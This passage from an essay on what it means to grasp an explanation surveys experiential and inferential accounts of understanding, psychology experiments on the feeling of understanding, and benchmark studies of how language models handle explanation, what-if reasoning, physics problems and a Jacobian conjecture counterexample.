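A disposition to have an experience explains how someone can still grasp a proposition when she isn't having the experience. After Mary has left her room, she still grasps that tomatoes are red when she thinks about it only in words, because she would call up an image of red if she needed one. Bourget also imagines someone whose mind is cross-wired, so that she experiences one proposition only when she tries to think about a different one. Being able to have the experience isn't enough for her to grasp the first proposition.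 Her thoughts about it must also get their content from her disposition to have the experience.

The electrician who answers an insurer's questions while thinking about something else might therefore grasp why the house burned down, if her thoughts about wires depend on experiences she would call up when necessary. This brings Bourget closer to the philosophers he criticizes, and he even calls lasting grasp "akin to an inferential ability". But Bourget still thinks the person must be disposed to have experiences, while an inferentialist thinks she must be disposed to reach correct conclusions.

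Abstract thought is the hardest test for experientialism. One kind of fact supervenes on another if facts of the first kind couldn't differ unless facts of the second kind did. For example, a teacher asks Sue whether the existence of a god who exists necessarily would supervene on the number of stars. It would, because such a god's existence couldn't differ at all. Sue can define supervenience, but she needs years of training before she can work this out. Bourget thinks that after this training she reasons in inner speech and is conscious of the claim's logical structure rather than of gods or stars.

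One objection is that Sue's brain might be able to do the same work unconsciously. Bourget replies that people do this work consciously, and that we have no reason to deny that consciousness helps cause the result unless we think consciousness never causes anything. His reply supports a claim about how people reason, but it doesn't show that unconscious reasoning with the same structure would lack anything that grasp requires.

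He also appeals to scientific theories that give consciousness a central role in reasoning. On global workspace theories, for instance, a content is conscious when the brain makes it widely available for decisions, memory and speech. But if consciousness is only this availability, then having a proposition in consciousness is just having it available for reasoning, and experientialism becomes a kind of ability account. If consciousness is something more, these theories don't show that the extra part matters for grasp.

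In *Grasping*, a draft of a book, Bourget (2021) accepts that one version of the inferential theory fits his cases. On this version, someone grasps a proposition if its content can drive her reasoning. But he argues that people can reason in this way only because they have the proposition in consciousness, which he compares to a computer's central processor. So he no longer treats inference and experience as rivals, and the dispute is about which explains the other.

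### Clear perception and matching

El Shazly, in *The Clarity of Understanding*, also thinks that grasp is prior to the abilities that go with understanding. On this account, grasping is a kind of conscious experience with its own feel, called clear perception. El Shazly concludes that understanding can't be passed on by testimony, since nobody can acquire clear perception by taking another person's word. The hearer who understands from the word "traffic" why somebody is late looks like a counterexample. El Shazly could say that the word only prompts him to see the connection for himself, which would also explain why the word "wiring" doesn't help the boy.

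According to Bourget, El Shazly claims that only perceptual experience is enough for grasp. Bourget disagrees, because he thinks Mary grasps redness just as well when she imagines it as when she sees it.

McSweeney thinks that having an experience is only one part of grasping. Suppose that someone has learned all about agave plants from books without pictures. She can tell you that one species has wider leaves than another, but when she sees the two plants she doesn't connect them with what she has read. McSweeney says that she doesn't grasp it. To grasp it, she has to match what she experiences with what she thinks. McSweeney takes this idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who called it fulfillment. It has three parts:

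1. a perception, or something like one, such as an image, a dream or a hallucination;
2. a thought about something, which needn't involve any imagery;
3. a further mental act that identifies what the person experiences with what she is thinking about.

The third part is more like seeing one thing as another than like judging that they are the same. It doesn't require the thought to be true, or the person to believe it.

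McSweeney also explains degrees of grasp differently. Matching a proposition with one experience usually brings only a partial grasp of it. A botanist who has grasped a proposition about a plant from a drawing can grasp it better by seeing a live plant, and better still by seeing the plant from another side. To grasp a proposition fully, a person would have to match it with every experience that fits it, which is hardly ever possible.

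McSweeney varies Mary's story in a way that separates the three accounts. When Mary leaves her room, the colors overwhelm and terrify her, and she has no idea that she is seeing red. By Bourget's 2017 definition, she grasps that the tomato is red if her experience presents it as red. By his later definition, she still doesn't grasp her old belief that tomatoes are red, because it doesn't yet draw on the experience. McSweeney denies that she grasps it, since she hasn't matched the belief with the experience. El Shazly would presumably say that her perception isn't clear.

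Matching can also go wrong, and McSweeney doesn't claim to say exactly when. Kimbap, a Korean dish, looks like Japanese maki but has sesame oil in the rice instead of vinegar. McSweeney thinks a diner who mistakes kimbap for maki can use what she sees to grasp that maki comes wrapped in seaweed, but can't use what she tastes to grasp that sushi rice contains vinegar. This seems right, but the diner can't tell from her own experience which match is correct. If grasp depends on getting matches right, grasp looks more like the reliable ability that Hu says matching presupposes.

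### Grasping that something is so and grasping why

In her black-and-white room, Jackson's Mary could explain why ripe tomatoes are red. A ripening tomato loses its green chlorophyll and builds up lycopene, which absorbs most blue and green light and reflects red. As Hu points out, Mary could also answer what-if questions about this. She seems to understand very well why tomatoes are red, although on Bourget's account she doesn't grasp *that* they are red.

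McSweeney distinguishes understanding that something is so from understanding why it is so. Someone at the start of a migraine grasps that she has one because she knows what it is like, but she may have almost no idea why she has it, which is a question for neuroscience. McSweeney is giving an account of the first kind of understanding, and allows that defenders of inferential and phenomenal accounts may be talking past each other. Strevens also points out that "grasp" has many meanings.

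Bourget thinks the two are more closely connected. In the book draft, he says that the understanding most epistemologists discuss is not what he means by grasping, but that they rely on grasping in his sense when they explain that understanding. He says that to grasp why something happened is to grasp the relevant propositions.

One of these could be that certain facts explain another, or that one set of laws follows from another. Bourget can therefore say that Strevens's woman, who knows only from an informant that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, doesn't have this entailment in consciousness. The case of the proof supports him, but it is the only one of his four main cases in which the person grasps how one thing follows from another, and also the one that best fits the inferential theory. Jane doesn't find out how smoke causes tumors, and the basketball doesn't explain why the sun is so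 large.

If grasping an explanation is the relation Bourget describes, people grasp much less of science than they seem to. He suggests that the contents of experience are roughly limited to what our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about, which includes people, danger and causes but not viruses, electrons or galaxies. He accepts that we probably can't fully grasp most abstract mathematical claims either. Mathematicians often use images of two or three dimensions as stand-ins for spaces with many dimensions, and Bourget thinks practice with formulas helps because it teaches people to call up such images.

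This fits how many people learn about gases, by picturing molecules. But suppose one student pictures the molecules vividly and keeps getting the pressure wrong, while another has hardly any imagery but gets it right in new cases and can give reasons. A physics teacher would say the second student understands better why the pressure rises. Bourget distinguishes how complete a grasp is from how good it is for a purpose, so he could say the first student's grasp is more complete but less useful. Scientific understanding would then depend mostly on usefulness, and the second student's grasp is useful because of the inferences she makes.

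If the two relations are different, the phenomenal account can be right about Mary and Jane without explaining what the electrician has that the boy lacks. Understanding-why might still require experience in some cases. Strevens holds that grasping an explanation requires grasping its components, and some explanations have experiences among their components. Suppose a woman with a migraine turns off the light because it makes her pain worse. Someone who had never felt pain could learn to predict this perfectly, but if nobody can grasp what pain is without feeling it, he would not fully grasp why she did it. An explanation that cites faulty wiring has no experience among its components, so this reason for requiring experience doesn't apply to it.

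## What experiments on people show about skill, grasp and the feeling of understanding

Researchers have studied real people who resemble Strevens's imaginary drilled physics student and Grimm's imaginary man with the unplugged refrigerator. Some can solve problems without grasping much about them, and others mistakenly feel that they understand something.

### A thousand physics problems

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who, by their own estimates, had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little difficulty with formulas or mathematics, but they had many well-known conceptual difficulties with basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

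In a common difficulty of this kind, a student can use the formula *v*² = 2*gh* to work out that a ball thrown straight up at 20 meters per second will rise about 20 meters, but still thinks that an upward force carries it until the force runs out. Once the ball has left the hand, the only forces on it are gravity and a little air resistance.

A student who believes in the upward force will get many questions wrong, such as which way the total force on the ball points while it is rising. Like Strevens's student, she is reliable only about the kinds of problem she has practiced, so the study shows only that skill at textbook problems can be too narrow to amount to grasp. To show that grasp is more than reliable inference, researchers would have to find students who also answered the conceptual questions correctly, even in unfamiliar cases, and still lacked grasp.

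Most of the rival accounts can explain these results. Hills can say that the students lack the abilities needed to handle similar cases, and Khalifa can say that they have a false belief about forces and so know less. The results also suggest that de Regt's test identifies a real ability, since these students could calculate exactly but apparently couldn't see the theory's qualitative consequences.

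Tests measure performance, so they can't easily show whether abilities constitute grasp or only result from it. Looking inside the mind might not settle the question either. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, points out that we might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if she often misapplies it, even if research showed that her brain encodes the law. If that hesitation is right, having the right model isn't enough for understanding unless the person can use it.

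Kim and Pak's study can't show whether the first few hundred problems helped, because every student had solved at least 300. Students who found mechanics hard may also have done extra problems to catch up, which would hide some of the benefit of practice.

### Rating one's understanding of a zipper

Keil's claim that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices rests on experiments that he published with Leonid Rozenblit in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

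1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

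People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have since found it in children and experts.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots or how to cook pasta, though they had to describe all of these in writing. Writing can be hard even for someone who grasps a mechanism perfectly well, like Lipton's person at the orrery, but this difference suggests that the difficulty of writing doesn't fully explain why people lost confidence in the third step.

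Another objection is that people misunderstood the first question. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told participants to consider a device's physical workings instead of what one can do with it, participants' estimates of their own understanding matched their explanations better. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

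Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, describe the two kinds of explanation that people may be mixing up. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit closes between the battery and the buzzer, and it also beeps to wake its owner. Someone who rates her understanding of alarm clocks highly may grasp the second explanation well but the first very little. Part of the illusion would then be a mistake about which explanation she grasps. This mistake probably does not explain the whole illusion, since Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found only that people's estimates became more accurate, not that they became correct.

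These experiments count against any view that equates understanding with the feeling that one understands, but not against Bourget's view, which distinguishes that feeling from experiencing the content of an explanation. They fit an ability account well, because people discovered how little they understood by trying to do something. But a deflationist can accept the results too, because trying to explain a zipper is also a good way to find out which facts about it one doesn't know.

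It is less clear whether scientists have the same illusion about their own subjects. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argued in 2009 that we should take the possibility seriously. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, from 2026, suggests that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the illusion will grow as such help becomes easier to get. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every causal explanation is incomplete, because every effect has many causes and conditions. A scientist who regards her explanation as provisional needn't be under any illusion, even if it leaves out a great deal. This seems right, and it matches the illusion found in the laboratory, where the participants' mistake was to rate their explanations as deeper than they were.

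### Overconfidence and hindsight

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that we should distrust the feeling of understanding because two well-known biases inflate it. He takes the feeling to be a kind of confidence that one has answered a question satisfactorily.

One bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99 percent of the time, but only 73 percent were. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, only 85 to 90 percent were right. Trout adds that physicists and economists are also overconfident when they reason about their own fields.

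The other bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they thought had happened, and lower ones for events they thought hadn't. After three to six months, 84 percent of them showed this bias.

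Trout connects this with explanation by pointing out that people explain events after they happen. Someone who knows how an event turned out tends to think it was bound to turn out that way, so an explanation can seem to fit better than it does. Because the explanation feels satisfying, she then stops looking for a better one.

Neither study asked people to explain anything or measured a feeling of understanding. Trout sees no reason to think people judge their answers to "why" questions any better, and Rozenblit and Keil's results support him, because their participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts.

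But Trout also denies that the feeling is positively correlated with how good an explanation is, and his figures don't support that. People were right more often when they gave longer odds. Their confidence overstated how likely they were to be right, but it can still help to tell which of two answers is more likely to be correct.

Trout has separate evidence that people can learn without any feeling of understanding. In experiments on speech, participants listened over several days to words spoken by several people. They later recognized the words faster and more accurately when they heard them in the same voices. They had learned to recognize details of those voices without being aware of it. Trout calls this a form of understanding, but it is at best a form of recognition, like the chicken sexer's skill, and the listeners didn't come to understand *why* anything was so.

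### When an "aha" is a good sign

Sometimes a solution comes to a person suddenly, with pleasure and a sense of certainty. Psychologists call this an "aha" experience, and they often study it with word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" (the answer is "cheese").

Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave puzzles like this one to more than 400 people, who said after each answer whether they had reached it by insight or by working through the possibilities. The answers people attributed to insight were correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the others. The differences were similar for two other kinds of word puzzle, at 38 versus 19 percent and 63 versus 34 percent.

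These figures don't show that insight is a better method than analysis. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* reports a proposal by Carola Salvi and colleagues that a solution enters consciousness by insight only after unconscious processing has finished. But someone working step by step can stop halfway and guess, especially if time is short, and guesses are often wrong.

If this proposal is correct, unconscious reasoning can find a solution, and the experience comes only at the end. This is a problem for Bourget's claim that people do such work consciously, although he could still say that a person doesn't grasp the solution until she is conscious of it.

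Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested whether an "aha" feeling marks a change in how a person sees a problem, as psychologists have often assumed. They gave 377 students four puzzles with coins and matchsticks. In one, students had to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three coins, which can be done by moving the corners. The students reported the first move they thought of, had up to three minutes to solve the puzzle, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the solution felt like an "aha".

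On the triangle puzzle, correct solutions had an average rating of 3.60 and incorrect ones 2.25. Nobody had told the students whether they were right, so the feeling was some indication of correctness. But across the four puzzles, ratings were highest when students had the right idea from the start, and lower when they began with a wrong idea and had to change it. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer they have had an "aha" from cues such as pleasure and ease. They acknowledge that some students may have changed how they saw the puzzle before reporting a first move.

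In Bourget's example, a student who finally sees how a proof works is supposed to gain something when her view of the proof changes. Wiley and Miller's results suggest that an "aha" feeling would be poor evidence of such a change, because people feel it at least as strongly when no change was needed.

The feeling might be a better guide to puzzles than to explanations because puzzle answers are easier to check. Someone who thinks of "cheese" can immediately check it against all three clues, whereas someone who thinks she knows how a zipper works has to try to explain it or take one apart to find out.

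### Producing the feeling artificially

An "aha" can also accompany a wrong answer. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found that incorrect solutions sometimes came with the experience, though it was weaker on average, with less pleasure and certainty. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, deliberately produced false insights by preparing people to expect words on a certain theme, then giving them anagrams that looked like one of those words but had a different solution. These false insights also felt weaker than true ones.

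In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested whether a feeling of insight could make an unrelated claim more convincing. Participants saw an incomplete claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with an anagram of the missing word ("oinliusl", for "illusion"). After at most 15 seconds, they saw the whole claim and rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). They then reported whether they had experienced an "aha" while working on the anagram.

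| | Average rating with an "aha" | Average rating without one |
|---|---|---|
| First sample (443 people with anagrams) | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| Second sample (434 people with anagrams) | 7.34 | 6.52 |

Solving an anagram provides no evidence about free will, so the feeling seems to have influenced people's judgments without giving them any reason to change their minds. *The dark side of Eureka*, an earlier paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, found a similar effect with factual statements, including false ones.

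The comparison in the table isn't conclusive, because the experimenters couldn't control who had an "aha" on which claim. Someone who already thought free will was an illusion might have found the missing word more easily, and so been more likely to have an "aha".

A second experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. Those who worked on the anagram while looking at the incomplete claim gave an average rating of 6.94. Those who solved the anagram first and saw the claim ten seconds later gave 5.98, about the same as people who rated the claim before they saw any anagram. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the feeling has to coincide with the claim. But the delayed group also never filled in the missing word themselves, and completing a sentence might make it more convincing even without an "aha".

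The effect is also small, about one point on a 12-point scale. It supports Trout's view that people use the feeling as a cue to truth, and it shows how that cue can mislead them, but not that it usually does. People who have to judge an answer quickly may do well to trust the feeling if it comes from that answer, because it accompanies correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

### When people say that someone understands

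In four experiments, Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo compared when people say someone "understands" with when they say someone "knows". If a person had very little explanatory information, participants were more reluctant to say she understood than to say she knew. Participants who drew this distinction more strongly also tended to be more willing to defer to potential experts.

This fits Hills's claim that understanding why takes more than knowing why. But Sliwa can say that "understands" sets a higher standard for the same kind of knowledge, since the difference came from how much explanatory information the person had.

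Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a 2006 experiment by Lombrozo and Susan Carey on explanations that cite a function, such as the explanation that a fawn has white spots because they hide it from predators. Participants accepted such an explanation only if they also thought the thing probably wouldn't have had the feature if the feature hadn't served that function. So people seem to expect a good explanation to imply something about what would have happened otherwise, as the modal account predicts. The experiment doesn't show that a person who accepts an explanation can answer many what-if questions about it.

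People may also consider consciousness when judging whether something understands. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute experiences to AI systems and that this affects whether they attribute understanding to them. They also cite research in which people valued a system's expressions of empathy less once they knew the empathy was artificial. But empathy concerns experiences such as grief, so people's reactions to artificial empathy are weak evidence about whether they would require a machine to have experiences before agreeing that it understood why a house burned down.

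## How language models perform on tests of explanation and inference

A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

Researchers have to test trained language models to find out what abilities they have. Predicting words is part of how a model acquired its abilities, but it isn't a full description of them. Some people conclude that a model can't reason because all it does is predict words, and Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy.

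### Matching questions to abilities

Most accounts of grasp mention abilities that researchers can test by asking questions. They could ask, for example, about Nadia's loaf, which stayed flat because she mixed the yeast with boiling water.

| Ability | Who asks for it | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an explanation | Hills, de Regt | Why did the loaf stay flat? |
| Answering what-if questions | Grimm, Hu | Would it have risen if the water had been lukewarm? |
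| Applying the explanation to a new case | Hills | Will yogurt set if the milk is at 85 °C when the culture goes in? |
| Recognizing instances | Strevens | Which of these are alive: yeast, baking powder, yogurt culture? |

Following an explanation is harder to test, because anyone can say "I see" without following it. A tester could present an unfamiliar explanation and then ask a question that a person could answer only by using it.

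Barman, Caron and colleagues made an early attempt at a match of this kind in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They start from the account of De Regt, a co-author, and propose using three types of question to measure how well an agent understands a phenomenon. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. What-if questions ask how things would differ in other circumstances, such as how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were four times as stiff (each bob up and down would take half as long). A tester can also ask what would happen if the spring broke, to see whether the agent knows when the usual formula no longer applies.

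Barman and colleagues argue that what-if questions alone aren't enough to test understanding. If we used only those questions, we would have nothing to say about an agent that can explain a phenomenon but can't reason about alternatives, and they think such an agent may still understand a little.

They also defend judging machines by what they do. Teachers find out whether students understand something by setting exams, not by inspecting their brains, so it seems arbitrary to demand a particular inner mechanism, or consciousness, from a machine. This is a good reason to start with behavior, but it doesn't show that an exam result means the same thing for a machine as for a student, since we already know a lot about how students go wrong.

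*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposed an earlier test, in which a human or artificial teacher explains a theory to a student and a referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues point out that a teacher who understands might have a hopeless student, and that if neither understands anything, their explanations could be equally bad. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately.

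Their own benchmark was only a proposal. According to notes published in November 2025 with an interview with de Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his colleagues had begun to study whether such a benchmark was possible. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extended the what-if questions to technology, where they can also concern changes to a device's design. Other researchers have built tests that cover parts of the proposal. For example, *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) introduces a test that scores a model's predictions and explanations together.

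### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A teacher will probably assume that a student who can define a haiku knows what one is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is safe for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

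Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts strings of text into correct and incorrect uses, and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if her interpretation is *f*\*. A machine might have an interpretation that no human has, which agrees with *f*\* on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly had nothing behind their facades. If machines are capable of it, a high score on an exam designed for people can be much weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

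To look for such cases, they used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The researchers then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

- When the models judged whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time. (The published figure is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.)
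- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40 percent of the time.
- When they had to edit something so that it became, or stopped being, an example, they also failed 40 percent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples of concepts and judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about 32 percent of the time. They conclude that the models' grasp of the concepts is incoherent, not just consistently mistaken. This conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, because its judgments contradicted its examples only about 2 percent of the time, yet it failed 52 percent of the editing tasks.

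The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people who can define a concept understand it. Like Strevens's biology student, real students often memorize definitions that they can't use. The study gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make, but it doesn't measure how often people who can define a slant rhyme fail to recognize one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how far the models' failures are specific to machines.

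The researchers also considered stricter keystones, which required some correct judgments about examples as well. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a high standard, since a model that was right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 35 percent of the time.

Their general point holds despite these objections. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes an older model, BERT, that did nearly as well as people on a test about arguments by exploiting accidental correlations in the data, which people taking such a test don't usually notice. The error rates are less useful now, because the seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. They also concern concepts rather than explanations. If Strevens is right that grasping an explanation requires grasping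 its components, a model that can't recognize instances of a concept will have trouble with explanations that use it, but the study didn't test this.

### What-if questions on newer models

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Such questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers scored the explanations. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each response into causal claims and checked whether the text supported each link. It also graded each response on points specific to the question, such as whether the response covered the important mechanisms. The final score was the average of the two parts.

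GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The most common fault in every model's weaker responses was a causal gap, where the response states a consequence without explaining how it would come about. Less often, GPT-5.5 reasoned as if the change imagined in the premise hadn't happened.

GPT-5.5 could lose points for skipping a step that any reader could fill in, and gain them for a clearly stated link that is false, because the first part of the score concerns what the text supports. Its score of 64.62 therefore doesn't mean that it gets a third of what-if questions wrong. The scores agree fairly well with human graders' (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders), but Wang and colleagues compare the models with each other and not with people, few of whom could trace the consequences of a world without smartphones in detail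 either.

Questions with definite answers avoid these problems but can have others. CounterBench contains yes-or-no questions about what would have happened in artificial causal systems if something had been different. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on 1,200 questions.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with medium reasoning | 52.1% |
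| OLMo-3-7B, after training on 4,000 examples | 63.0% |
| Random forest, a simple statistical classifier | 79.1% |

It would be surprising if models had made no progress at all on what-if reasoning between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol. More likely, the questions or the answer key are flawed, and the classifier has learned patterns in the answers that have little to do with causes. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure, and can fail it for reasons unrelated to that ability.

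A model that really fails a test may still have some of the ability being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failure on very large versions of a logic puzzle isn't enough to conclude that a model doesn't think, because abilities come in degrees and people fail on large puzzles too. The same applies to what-if questions. Leila gets some of them wrong but still partly grasps why the coffee spilled.

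In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), AI systems had to discover the laws of invented universes. In one group of five trials, drag followed an unusual law. All five runs made accurate enough predictions, but only one found the right exponent. With gravity, four of five runs found that the force fell off with roughly the 2.3rd power of distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance divided it by about 4.9 instead of 4, but only one of the five passed the test of long-range predictions. The researchers had completed less than half of the planned trials, so we can't infer from these figures how often either result occurs. But they do show that a system can make good predictions from a wrong explanation, or bad ones after finding an important part of the right one.

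Models can also use experiments to correct their explanations. In a log from *EurekaBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 first explained a weaker brain response to the second reading of a passage as an effect of repetition. It then tried playing the same paragraph three times in a row. The response to the second presentation was stronger than to the first, so the model dropped that explanation and attributed the earlier result to the passage's position in the recording. This experiment is close to what Woodward means by an intervention, because the words stayed the same while their position changed. The log is one example of good reasoning and doesn't establish how typical such reasoning is.

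### Unpublished problems in physics

The best recent evidence about new cases comes from physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. As far as they knew, none of the answers was publicly available. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighboring specialty would need much longer.

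With access to the internet and programming tools, GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The one problem it missed, which no model solved, was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve.

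Many of the problems are variations on published work. One is about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to see which of the paper's equations depend on the number of dimensions, change them and solve the new ones numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, although some of them don't hold in four dimensions.

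Astra is therefore unlike the Korean physics students, who were reliable only on types of problem they had practiced. It probably relies on a lot of memorized physics, because it still solved 46 problems without internet access, and some of these require formulas that the researchers hadn't supplied. But a formula for five dimensions has to be adapted to answer a question about four, and adapting it falls under the abilities on Hills's list to handle similar but not identical cases.

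Chandra and colleagues ran each model on this test only once per condition, and some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so an answer may have leaked. They also graded only the final answers. A wrong derivation is unlikely to produce a correct number that nobody could guess, but Astra didn't have to explain why its answers were right. Another test, *PHYRD* (2026), comes closer to requiring such an explanation. It includes 43 problems that change an object or condition in a published result, so the solver has to work out which of the original relations still hold and derive new ones where they don't.

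Chandra and colleagues add, from experience rather than measurement, that current models have poor taste in research problems and aren't good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. Taste in problems isn't part of grasping an explanation on any of the rival accounts, but knowing how to simplify a problem might be on de Regt's, because using a theory skillfully includes deciding what to leave out.

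### A counterexample that is easier to check than to explain

In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. Such a map turns a list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

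The counterexample fits on a few lines. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, it turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

1. *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it with a computer proof checker.

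Someone who has checked all this knows that the conjecture is false and can follow every step of the calculation, but may have no idea why the map works. The mathematician Terence Tao says in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, that the counterexample looks like "a massive miracle", because well over a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out. He then explains most of the miracle, building on a geometric explanation that others found after the counterexample was discovered.

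The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. Suppose the cubic has roots 1, 2 and 5. Any of these could be the root of the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic, and the multiplication can't be undone. But if we already know that the linear factor's root is near 5, we can still identify it after a small change in the factors. If the roots move to 1.01, 2.01 and 4.99, the linear factor's root is 4.99. So, once we fix how the factors are scaled, we can undo the multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

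With this explanation, we can answer what-if questions that we can't answer from the calculation. For instance, if the linear and quadratic factors shared the root 5, a small change might give the roots 4.99 and 5.01, and we couldn't tell which came from which factor. The construction therefore has to exclude shared roots.

One step remains partly unexplained. The suitable pairs of factors form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape, so one must take a three-dimensional slice of the right shape. Only one of the three types of slice works. Tao can show by calculation that it does, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

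They also say that AI systems in general don't explain their answers, which is too strong. Models can give explanations when asked, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. The map doesn't show whether Fable had anything like the explanation in terms of roots, because a formula can be correct whether or not its discoverer understood it.

### What correct answers can establish

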